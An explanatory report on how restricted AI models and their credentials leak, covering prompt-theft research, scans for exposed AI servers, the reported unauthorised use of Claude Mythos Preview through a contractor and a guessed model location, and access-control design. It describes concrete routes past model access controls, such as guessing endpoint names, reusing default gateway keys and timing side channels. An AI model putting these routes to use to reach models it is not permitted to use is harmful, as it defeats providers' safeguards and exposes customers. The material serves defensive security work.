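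Microsoft's AI researchers published some image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with a link for downloading them. In September 2023 the security company Wiz disclosed that the link mistakenly opened the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link, which was set to expire in 2051, also allowed visitors to change and delete files, so a stranger could have tampered with the models that other people were downloading.

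After Wiz reported the link, Microsoft cancelled it and said it had exposed no customer data. Microsoft staff had published the address themselves, so nobody had needed to guess it. The staff had misunderstood how much access the link gave, which is an easy mistake when the permissions are part of a long string that people rarely read.

Chatbot users have made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In August 2025, people who had pressed a button to share their ChatGPT or Grok conversations discovered that the conversations were appearing in Google searches. They presumably meant the link for a friend, but Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* explains that creating it also made the content available to search-engine crawlers. OpenAI later removed the feature.

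### Secrets planted in AI prompts

Secret links and keys increasingly pass through AI services because people paste code and documents into prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an investigation into where this text goes after it leaves the customer. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and his team sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing invented web addresses and credentials that had no legitimate use.

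According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, each invented secret appeared in only one prompt, so its use proved that someone had read that prompt. The researchers controlled the systems behind the web addresses and the cloud accounts behind the keys, so they could record every attempt to use either.

Dragos found evidence of break-ins at at least three companies that host AI models. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for accounts at Amazon's cloud service. They tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same machines, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Other researchers plant fake keys on servers instead of in prompts. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes decoy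 servers with files of realistic cloud credentials that alert the researchers when a thief uses one.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some customers buy access through a marketplace, where resellers compete to pass their requests to a model. Several resellers could read and keep prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Some providers based in the United States forwarded prompts to AI organisations in China, and one planted link appeared in a company's internal chat there. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened it later.

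Some of the customers' privacy settings made no apparent difference. With zero data retention, a provider is supposed to store neither the prompt nor the answer. Dragos sent planted links with this option switched on, and people still opened them several days later. Moore explained that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The first company may keep its promise and still pass the text to a second company that made no such promise.

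A used key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link. A program that checks links for safety or fetches previews might open an address without anyone having read the prompt, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for making tens of thousands of requests with someone else's key. In either case, the secret had spread further than the customer intended, which defeats protection that relies on nobody else having the link.

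The counts are also minimums, because a thief who copied a secret and never used it would have gone unnoticed. But the study doesn't show that all AI providers leak. Its most serious findings concern hosting companies and resellers, and Moore suggests going directly to a leading provider as one way to avoid them. OpenRouter, a service that distributes customers' requests among many providers, removed three of them after the findings. It also stopped offering 125 endpoints under zero data retention until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said its own systems were not involved in the breach, and neither it nor Dragos named the three providers.

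The main danger for a restricted model is that its customers also use other AI services. An engineer at the pump company might ask a cheap coding assistant to repair the program that calls heron-2, and that program contains the endpoint, the identifier and perhaps the key. If the assistant is an AI agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself), the engineer may not notice it sending these details, since Moore found that agents readily send whatever they can read, including credentials. The text might then pass through a reseller that heron-2's provider has never heard of. Nothing in the Dragos experiment suggests that weights leak in this way, and they are far too large for a prompt, but a link to where they are stored would fit.

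### Scanning the internet

Scanning can find machines whose names nobody has guessed or leaked. Most internet services still use 32-bit addresses, of which there are only about 4.3 billion. In 2013 Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that let a single computer check nearly every public address for a given kind of service in about 45 minutes. Keeping an address unannounced therefore does little to hide a machine. According to Hackaday, a machine starts receiving unsolicited traffic as soon as it goes online at a new address.

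The newer internet addresses have 128 bits, and nobody can check them all. But a server also needs a name that people can use, and a safety measure called certificate transparency makes many of these names public. A website that offers encrypted connections has a certificate, issued by a recognised authority, which browsers use to check that the visitor has reached the right site. Authorities have sometimes issued certificates to impostors, so the makers of the main browsers expect each new certificate to appear in public logs, where the rightful owner of a name can spot a false certificate. Anyone can read these logs, so an engineer who gets an ordinary certificate for a hidden test server makes its name public. The owner can avoid this with a certificate that covers a group of names without listing them.

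The security company Intruder used these logs to look for AI systems and described the results in an article for The Hacker News. It collected just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services. Many had no authentication, often because it was off by default and the owners had never turned it on. More than 90 of the exposed systems were platforms for building and managing AI agents, in sectors including government and finance. A visitor could have changed how those agents worked or read what people told them.

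Intruder also examined Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own computer. The researchers sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and about 1,600 (31 per cent) answered. They stopped there for ethical reasons, so they learned only that a stranger could use these models.

Other companies have reported different counts. SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, and Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 endpoints. The figures can't be added together or treated as estimates of the same total. Intruder's method started from certificate logs, so it would have missed servers with an address but no certificate, including many home machines. SentinelOne and Censys scanned over roughly ten months, so their total includes machines that were online for only part of that time.

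All these companies sell security or privacy products and benefit when the problem looks large, so adjectives such as "critical" call for caution. There is less reason to doubt the basic finding, because several companies using different methods found thousands of machines that their owners probably didn't mean to open to the public.

Attackers also search for AI deployments. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, runs decoy machines, called honeypots, that record whoever contacts them. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning for Your AI Deployments and Middleware* summarises two campaigns that GreyNoise recorded between October 2025 and January 2026. One tried to make AI software send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The other tried large numbers of possible model endpoints to see which would answer.

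The second campaign made 80,469 connections over eleven days from 28 December 2025 and tried at least 73 model endpoints, according to Plurilock, another security company. It used harmless questions whose answers help to show which model is replying. A defender who looked only for dangerous prompts would probably have ignored them.

It isn't certain who was responsible. Zenity Labs thought attackers, not researchers, were probably behind the campaign to redirect requests, but did not say the same of the search for models. Plurilock reported, however, that attempts to exploit hundreds of known software flaws had previously come from the two addresses most active in that search. Security researchers sometimes test flaws on decoy machines, but this history seems more typical of people trying to break in.

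According to Plurilock, they wanted proxies, which are servers that pass a company's requests on to a commercial AI model. A company may set one up so that its employees' programs can share a single key. If the proxy doesn't check who is using it, anyone who finds it can use the model at the company's expense. Intruder found 518 models on exposed servers that were passing requests to frontier models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

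Of the things these scans find, unprotected proxies probably matter most to the provider of a restricted model. If the pump company puts its heron-2 key on such a proxy, a stranger who finds it can use the model without guessing its name or stealing the key. The provider's authorization check won't stop the stranger, because the requests come from the pump company's own server with its genuine key. To detect the stranger, the provider would have to notice a change in the questions or a sudden, large increase in their number.

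The surveys otherwise provide little evidence about restricted models, because they mainly cover ordinary servers whose owners had not tried to hide them, and none of the counts includes a confirmed restricted model. A scan from outside won't find weights on a private network, and if a restricted model shares an endpoint with the provider's public models, the scan will find an address that every paying customer already has. An owner should still assume that strangers will quickly discover any test server, proxy or storage service that accepts connections from the internet.

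Scanning can also turn up records that contain other secrets. In 2025 Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, a company that makes chatbot and image apps. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. Anyone who copied a token could have taken over that user's account. The researchers found the server on 22 April, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it since mid-February, so an attacker could have found it without running a scan.

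### Leaks from a developer's own organisation

A developer can keep its servers off the public internet and still record their locations in many business documents. Purchase orders name data centres and vendors, contracts list the customers who have access, and support messages often include endpoints and error logs. Business staff need to share these documents, which are usually less well protected than the weights.

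In October 2026 Anthropic reportedly suffered an intrusion into its internal business systems. Access to such systems can show an intruder who the company's suppliers and customers are, and some of them may be easier to attack than the company. It does not by itself give the intruder access to the weights or permission to use a restricted model. After such an intrusion, a developer can replace any passwords and keys that were in the exposed documents, but it has to assume that the intruder now knows where its data centres are.

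Employees can also see more than their own work requires. News reports in November 2026 described how widely technical details were visible inside OpenAI. An engineer who can look up how another team runs its service will repair faults faster and may notice mistakes that team has missed. But the same access lets an attacker who takes over one employee's account read about systems that employee has never worked on.

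Suppose that 30 people need to know where a model's weights are stored, but 3,000 can look it up, and that an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over any given account in a year. If the accounts are independent, the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of taking over at least one account that can look up the location. If only the 30 can look it up, the chance is about 3 per cent. The chance is higher than that if the attacker can tell from job titles who the 30 are and concentrates on them.

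## The Claude Mythos Preview access of April 2026

In April 2026 a small group of people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission, starting on the day the company announced it. The first account was Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had viewed. Other outlets repeated the story, and some changed it. Anthropic has confirmed little, so the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

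### The sequence of events

According to Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside*, Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post in a content store that anyone could read in late March 2026. The draft described an unreleased model with the internal code name Capybara, later known publicly as Claude Mythos. Fortune was the first to report that the model existed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. This account does not depend on Bloomberg's source. The leak probably did little to help the group find the model, since Anthropic published the name itself on 7 April.

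The more important leak came from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models for several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to many AI models. It links the hacking groups TeamPCP and Lapsus$ to the breach, in which the thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards. Bloomberg's source said the exposed data revealed the format Anthropic used for the locations of its other models, but nobody else has confirmed this.

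Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restricted release on 7 April. According to Bloomberg, a handful of users in a private online forum got access to it the same day. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, describes the forum as a Discord channel. Its members look for information about unreleased models, and some run bots that search unsecured websites for details that Anthropic and other developers have posted there.

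The group reportedly made "an educated guess about the model's online location" from the format that the Mercor breach had revealed. They also had help from someone who had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software because they had tested models for a company Anthropic had hired. Bloomberg did not name the company, for security reasons.

The passage's wording suggests that this contractor was also Bloomberg's source. If so, the source was well placed to know how the group got in, but also had an obvious interest in making the access sound harmless. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, and that it had not given Mythos any cybersecurity tasks but had built simple websites instead, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

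Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. The group had supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). A demonstration is good evidence that somebody could use the model, but it can't show how the group had used the model during the previous two weeks. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

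Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. In that statement, it did not confirm the guess, the contractor's role or the date.

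On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state agency, issued a bulletin about the model, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Citing public reporting, the agency put the number of unauthorised users at three. It added that, according to Anthropic, the company had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. This is the closest thing to an admission that the access happened, since there would otherwise have been little to revoke. But the agency reported Anthropic's statement second-hand, without citing a document or dating the revocation. It also dated the model's release to 14 April, a week late, so its other details call for some caution.

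Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it. If both this account and the bulletin are correct, the group had access to the model for two to three weeks.

On the available evidence, the episode was unauthorised use of a hosted model. None of these accounts claims that anyone took the weights. Fortune's headline says that users "leaked" the model, but the article describes people using a running model. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, an analysis for The Verge, explicitly distinguishes the episode from a wholesale theft of the model.

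### Where the accounts differ

Bloomberg's phrase "online location" is vague, and other accounts differ on what it meant. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* both reported that the group had guessed a web address. In *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Underhill (2026) that the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name".

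Fry's version closely resembles the invented case of the student who guesses the name heron-2. If the group guessed a web address instead, Mythos may have had its own page or server inside the vendor environment. Both versions could be true, because some cloud platforms put the model identifier in the web address of each request. The published evidence doesn't settle the question, but the difference matters less than it may seem, because in either case a server accepted a request for a model that the group had no permission to use.

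Reports also differ on whose credentials the group used. In the passage Slashdot reproduced, the contractor had their own permission, and SiliconANGLE likewise refers to a forum member's credentials. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, from the investment news site Value The Markets, claims instead that the contractor exploited shared accounts and keys. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also mentions shared credentials.

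If credentials were shared, the contractor may have lent one to friends on Discord, which would explain how a handful of people could all use the model. Or the contractor may have borrowed a colleague's key, perhaps one with wider permissions. Borrowing would be more serious for the vendor, because its logs would show the wrong user and closing the contractor's own account would not have ended the access. Value The Markets is a weak source for the claim that credentials were shared, and Bloomberg's account does not depend on it.

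The number of people is also uncertain, though "a handful" is consistent with three. Some confusion may come from counting everyone in the Discord channel, when only a few members may have accessed the model. An exact number would have to come from the logs, and even those would record credentials and machines rather than people.

Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens, one of the experts Information Security Buzz consulted, said that Anthropic had detected and contained the breach. Hart wrote that a reporter had uncovered it. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" fits Hart's version better. Information Security Buzz also reported that the group had made many attempts before it succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with access on the first day unless all the attempts came within a few hours. Whether there were many attempts matters because a series of failed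 requests for models that don't exist should have alerted the vendor or Anthropic.

Breached.Company claims in its headline that the group entered "through Mercor's backdoor", which goes further than Bloomberg's account. The group got the naming format from Mercor's breach and its access from a contractor for an unnamed company. That company might be Mercor, but Bloomberg's published account doesn't establish this.

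### A failure of secrecy or an insider's misuse

Many commentators treated the episode as a failure of secrecy. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that all it took was "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". On this view, Anthropic had in effect relied on a secret name to protect its most dangerous model, even though outsiders already knew the pattern the name followed.

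But Varadarajan's list begins with a contractor, and the episode also looks like misuse by an insider. The same guess would have failed for anyone without a credential that the vendor environment accepted. Sarkar called it the oldest trick in the book, meaning the impersonation of someone who already has access.

According to Bloomberg, the group needed both the guess and the contractor's access. Which single change would have stopped them depends on what the contractor's account was allowed to do. Perhaps the account had no permission to use Mythos, and the server failed to check. Perhaps the server did check, but the account's permissions were so broad that they covered Mythos by accident. Or the contractor's job may have been to test Mythos.

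| Change | No permission for Mythos, and no check | Permissions too broad | Contractor assigned to test Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguessable name | Delays the group until the name leaks | Delays the group until the name leaks | No effect, as the contractor knows the name |
| Permission check for each model | Stops the group | No effect, as the account passes | No effect, as the account passes |
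| Account limited to assigned models | No effect unless the server enforces the limit | Stops the group | No effect on the contractor |
| Faster detection | Shortens the access | Shortens it if someone questions the use | Shortens it if someone questions the use |

An unguessable name would have made the Mercor data useless for this purpose. It would also have been an easy precaution, and Anthropic had time to take it, since the Mercor breach, as Hart points out, was known before the model's release. The group would then have had to find the name elsewhere. Around 50 organisations needed the name from the start, and the group's bots were already searching places such as GitHub, where programmers sometimes publish configuration files by mistake. The contractor might also have come across it at work. A random name would probably have kept the group out on 7 April, but it is much less certain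 that it would have kept them out until 21 April.

A permission check for each model would have blocked the group no matter how it found the name or whether it guessed a web address or a model identifier. The check would have failed only if the account already had permission, either because someone had set its permissions too broadly or because the group had borrowed a key from someone entitled to use Mythos.

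An anonymous Slashdot commenter guessed that this was what went wrong, and that Anthropic had let a single permission for preview models cover Mythos too. That would explain the source's claim that the group could use many other unreleased models, but a missing check would explain it equally well. Either way, the problem would have started before Mythos existed, and the group would simply have had a more interesting model to look for after the launch.

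If the vendor used one key of its own for all its workers' requests to Anthropic, and some of those workers had been assigned to test Mythos, then any worker's request for Mythos would have reached Anthropic's server as a request from a permitted customer for a permitted model. Only the vendor could have told one worker from another, so the missing check would have been the vendor's. The Next Web interprets the episode in roughly this way, as a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor that held credentials. Anthropic's statement that its own systems were unaffected is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

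The contractor's account could have been restricted by device and duration as well as by model. If the credential had worked only on a vendor-managed computer, the contractor's friends could not have used it from home, though the contractor could still have run requests for them. An expiry date might also have helped. Slashdot's extract refers to contract work the person had already done, while The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed. If the work had finished, an account that expired with it would have cut off access before the launch.

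Faster detection could not have prevented the first request, but it could have prevented most of the two weeks of access that followed. The group disguised its requests, and a filter for suspicious questions would have had little reason to flag a request for a simple website. It would have been much simpler to compare the accounts using Mythos with the accounts permitted to use it. With so few approved organisations, an extra account should have stood out. This comparison requires the same list of permitted accounts as the permission check, so an owner who has the list might as well have the server refuse requests from any other account.

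In two weeks, a group with worse intentions could have collected software vulnerabilities before anyone revoked its access.

The scenario in the table's third column, in which the contractor was supposed to be testing Mythos, would be the clearest case of insider misuse. It is also the hardest to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, because a person assigned to test a model does not normally have to guess where it is. The guess suggests that the contractor had legitimate access to some models but not to this one. If so, authorization most likely failed, either because the server did not check for permission or because the permission was too broad. The last obstacle was then that the contractor did not know the model's location, whether or not anyone at Anthropic or the vendor had intended to rely on that.

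This conclusion depends on one person's account, and that person may have had reasons to exaggerate how clever the guess was or to play down the use of someone else's key. If the group did borrow a key from an authorised tester, the guess matters less and the vendor's handling of credentials matters more.

### What outside specialists concluded

Most of the specialists journalists quoted commented within two days, and many worked for companies that sell security products. They had generally read the same Bloomberg report, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happened. Some also recommended remedies that resembled their companies' products. Varadarajan, for example, recommended decoys, and his company makes decoy systems.

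Their claim that the method was ordinary was stronger. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, told Hart that the incident was an "entirely imaginable" failure of a kind the industry had been dealing with for 20 years. IANS also described the techniques as well known. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, this is hard to dispute, and Anthropic and its vendor could have planned for such a failure.

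Olejnik also pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, and Hart concluded that the company had not watched closely enough. John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs thought it odd that such access could go unnoticed. The two-week gap supports their criticism, although Anthropic may have seen less of what happened in a vendor's systems than in its own.

Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, called the episode a "boundary failure between trusted environments". This is probably the short description that best fits the evidence, because it accounts for the vendor's part without implying that anyone broke into Anthropic. Underhill recommends giving outside workers the least access they need and making endpoints hard to predict, which covers both explanations.

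David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies, so a leak was "bound to happen". Wider access does generally make leaks more likely, but the Discord group reportedly got in through a contractor who evaluated models, not through an employee of one of those companies. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had done so.

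Gallagher, by contrast, thought there had probably been no significant exposure, because nobody had issued a public warning. That inference is weak too, because Anthropic apparently learned about this group from a reporter, and a more careful group might not have talked to one. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, made the more modest point to Hart that the episode showed how many people might be able to do the same thing without much technical skill, and that others who want such a model have a great deal of money.

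Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck blamed the publicity, comparing Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to break into a target. Hart agreed that calling the model too dangerous to release had made it an obvious target. The group got in on the day of the announcement, which fits this explanation, but its members were already hunting for unreleased models and would probably have tried a less famous one.

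### Anthropic's later statements

The California bulletin has the fullest account of the outcome attributed to Anthropic, which is that the company revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. Taken literally, this contradicts the source's claim about other unreleased models. The claim may have been false, or Anthropic may have closed off those models at the same time and considered the matter finished. A published explanation would have to cover which models the account could reach, whose credential the group used, and whether the server had checked that the credential had permission to use Mythos.

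When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that outsiders and insiders might gain unauthorised access to information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It mentioned foreign states, people hired under a false identity, and employees pressured to share secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that the company had delayed training a new base model, partly to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights. Training stopped for more than a month.

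Neither news report mentions the April access, but both are short summaries of a 335-page document. The delay is also no evidence that the April group came close to accessing any weights, since a developer has many other reasons to worry about theft.

Another warning in the filing is closer to what happened in April. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out. A vendor environment is one such channel, and someone trying to reach a model available through several channels only has to get past the weakest checks.

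## Access control for a model reached over a network

If strangers might know a restricted model's endpoint and identifier, the provider has to check who sent each request, whether that person is allowed to use that model, and whether the permission is still in force before answering. These controls protect a running model against unauthorised use but don't protect the stored weights from theft.

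### The controls in order

Before accepting any requests, the provider has to verify who the customer is. This may mean checking official records and the applicant's authority to sign for a company, or a passport and photograph for an individual. The check keeps out people who would fail vetting under their own names, and it gives the provider someone to question if something goes wrong. However, a front company with real papers can pass it. An honest applicant can also pass and later lend the account to someone else, which the provider may not notice if it checks identity only once and the account lasts for years.

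After this check, the provider issues a credential. A permanent key is the simplest kind and the easiest to steal and reuse. It is safer for the engineer to sign in each morning and receive a token that names her and expires after about an hour. The provider signs the token digitally, so nobody can alter the name or expiry time. The provider can also tie the token to her computer. A chip in the computer holds a private key that nobody can copy out, the computer signs each request with that key, and the provider's server rejects requests without the right signature. Someone who copies the token from a log therefore can't use it on another machine.

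An intruder who controls the engineer's computer can still send requests from it. Short-lived tokens also help less if her program stores the credential it uses to obtain new ones, because a thief can steal that credential instead. A program that runs overnight has nobody to sign in for it, which tempts engineers to go back to permanent keys.

The permission check, which comes next, stops a person with a genuine credential from using a model that the provider has not assigned to them. It often fails because one route to the model lacks the check. For example, a provider might check permission when a customer picks a model from a menu on its website, but not when a program sends the model's name directly. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on web security, advises developers to check permission on every request, because an attacker needs only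 one route that they forgot. OWASP also recommends making the decision on the server, since users can tamper with anything on their own machines, and its checklist for developers recommends using a single component to check permission across the whole site.

The check can also fail because the server can't read its list of permissions, for example when a database is down. OWASP recommends refusing everyone in that case. This is a difficult choice for a provider whose customers pay for uninterrupted service, so the provider should make it before an outage occurs.

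Rate limits cap how much one person or device can request in a given time. OWASP suggests setting them low enough to discourage automated attacks but above what the work requires. For a restricted model, that still allows an attacker many requests, because legitimate users need many automated requests to scan a large body of code for flaws. Rate limits can't prevent harm that takes only a single answer, but they are more useful against someone who wants to train an imitation of the model on its answers. If that takes a million answers and each account gets 500 a day, one account would need 2,000 days, but 50 stolen accounts would need only 40.

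Logging lets the provider discover misuse and work out what an intruder obtained, though it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. The log should include refused requests, and a person or program has to react to it. As OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) puts it, "great logging with no alerting is of minimal value". The provider also has to keep the records long enough to investigate an intrusion discovered late. If nobody notices an intruder for two months, a provider that keeps records for 30 days, Anthropic's default for its Mythos models, will have lost the first month's prompts.

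Revocation ends access that the provider has already granted, and it can easily be incomplete. Cancelling an employee's password may leave a session open or a second key working. OWASP's checklist therefore calls for ending sessions when the permission behind them ends, and for disabling unused accounts. Short-lived tokens limit how long leftover access lasts, because a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires, even if the provider has closed the account.

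### A contractor asks for model B

Suppose a testing firm has assigned a contractor to model A, and an unreleased model B runs behind the same endpoint. The contractor guesses B's name and sends the usual request with the usual token, but names B instead of A. The request arrives at a gateway, the server that forwards requests to the models.

One kind of gateway checks only the token. The contractor's token has a genuine signature and has not expired, so the gateway finds the machines running B and forwards the prompt, and the contractor gets an answer. The gateway has worked as programmed, which was only to establish who was asking.

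A gateway with default deny checks the token in the same way and then consults a list of permissions, *P*, in which each entry pairs a user with a model. It forwards the request only if

the token is valid **and** (user, model) ∈ *P*.

The list contains (contractor, A) but not (contractor, B), so the gateway rejects the contractor's request for model B. It does so whether the contractor guessed the model's name, bought it or read it in a newspaper. No one at the provider had to foresee the attempt and write a rule against it.

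Default deny also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the provider forgets to add a customer to the list, that customer can't use the model and will complain. If the provider allowed every request it hadn't specifically banned, a forgotten ban would let in someone with no reason to report it.

| The contractor requests | Gateway that checks only the token | Gateway that denies by default |
|---|---|---|
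| Model A | Answer from A | Answer from A |
| Model B, which exists | Answer from B | "Model not available" |
| Model C, which does not exist | "No such model" | "Model not available" |

A default-deny gateway gives the same refusal whether the requested model doesn't exist or the user lacks permission to use it. If the refusals differed, someone who guessed a name such as heron-2 could confirm that the model exists. The existence of an unreleased model may be a commercial secret, and an intruder who has confirmed its name knows it is worth looking for an account with permission to use it.

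Even if the gateway refuses every request in the same words, its response time can reveal whether a model exists. If it looks for the model before checking permission, refusing a request for B, which exists, may take a few milliseconds longer than refusing one for C, which doesn't, and someone guessing names can measure the difference over many attempts. The gateway can avoid most of this problem by checking the permission list first. Nobody has permission to use a model that doesn't exist, so requests for B and C then fail at the same step.

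If a provider returns the same error for a restricted model as for one that does not exist, a customer who mistypes the name of a model it has paid for will get an unhelpful message. The provider can make up for this by showing each customer a list of the models that customer may use. It should still distinguish the two cases in its own logs, because repeated refusals for real, unannounced models are more worrying than repeated typing errors.

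Web developers call the token-only gateway's mistake broken access control, and OWASP ranks it as the most serious security risk in web applications, as it did in 2021. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) reproduces OWASP's current description, which includes guessing the address of a privileged page while signed in as an ordinary user. In OWASP's example, a bank's web addresses contain the account number, and a customer who changes 901 to 523 sees a stranger's transactions. Random account numbers would be harder to guess, but OWASP considers them generally insufficient without a check on who may open the account.

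On average, 3.73 per cent of the applications in OWASP's 2025 data had at least one access control weakness. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80 per cent, so OWASP's ranking depends on severity as well as frequency. The rate for access control may well be too low. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly covers what testers can automate, and a program can easily check whether a page opens but often can't determine whether the user should have access to it.

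### Keys that opened too much

A permission check does not help when a stolen credential has permission for everything. LiteLLM, the program whose compromise Tom's Hardware linked to the Mercor breach, is a gateway that companies run between their applications and the AI providers they pay. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of these, 191 had no key set, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 still used the example.

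Setting the administrator key also turns authentication on. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without one treated every visitor as an administrator, the opposite of default deny. An administrator can read the key for each AI provider the gateway uses, and the prompts and answers passing through it. If the pump company had connected heron-2 to such a gateway, a stranger could have copied the company's heron-2 key and perhaps used it from anywhere.

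Wiz's count comes from one scan and doesn't show whether any of these gateways led to a restricted model. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 LiteLLM installations, but Wiz thought most were decoys or test systems, so that scan can't show whether the problem has grown. LiteLLM's developers regard a missing administrator key as the operator's mistake, not a vulnerability, and their guide tells operators to replace the example key. But nearly two-thirds of the gateways that accepted the example key had no administrator key set, and LiteLLM could have prevented those cases by refusing to start without one.

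LiteLLM has also had a flaw much closer to the contractor's case. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a missing permission check in older versions, which let anyone with an ordinary account change the gateway's settings and take it over. LiteLLM has fixed it. Check Point advises companies to confirm that the limits on users' roles are enforced. The provider of a restricted model could do this with little effort by creating a test account with permission for model A only and having it request every other model each night, since any answer would reveal a fault.

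An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a private key in code on the public site GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, according to GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys. GitGuardian described grok-2.5V as apparently unreleased, research-grok-2p5v-1018 as a development model, and tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04 as private. The key therefore seems to have given access to several models that xAI was not offering to the public, although these labels are GitGuardian's and xAI did not comment.

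GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Its removal would not by itself have stopped anyone who had already copied the key. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless for almost the whole period. A key restricted to the models the employee was working on would probably have exposed far fewer than 60.

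That July, Marko Elez of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published another xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key gave access to more than four dozen models. Quartz's *A DOGE staffer just leaked access to xAI’s AI brain* put the number at 52 or more, including the newly created grok-4-0709. This leak is weaker evidence about restricted models than the first, because a newly created model may already have been released. Still, the key apparently gave a government employee access to dozens of models, which is a lot for any one outside user to need.

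### Partners, vendors and resellers

A provider can vet an organisation, but it usually relies on that organisation to choose and supervise the people who use the model. Suppose the pump company has 5,000 staff, 40 of whom should use heron-2. If the provider issues the company a single key, only the company's handling of that key keeps the other 4,960 from using the model. Individual accounts for the 40 would make each request traceable, but the provider would still depend on the company to report when somebody left or changed jobs.

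The company's sign-in system can pass on this knowledge automatically by sending the provider a signed statement for each engineer, giving her name, her project and whether the company manages her computer. The provider might then answer her requests only if she is working on the heron-2 project, from a managed computer, before the contract ends. OWASP calls this attribute-based access control and prefers it to permissions based on job roles alone, partly because it works better between organisations. The checks are only as accurate as the company's records, though, and an intruder who controls the sign-in system can forge the statements. OWASP also recommends regular reviews for "privilege creep", in which people end up with more access than anyone intended.

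Shared accounts at a vendor also give testers access to models they don't need. Suppose that a firm employs 40 testers and assigns each of them to two of ten models. If they all use one account, it needs permission for all ten. Each tester can then use eight models unrelated to their work, and even a perfect permission check won't stop them. When one tester leaves, the firm has to change the password for the other 39, and it may put this off because of the inconvenience.

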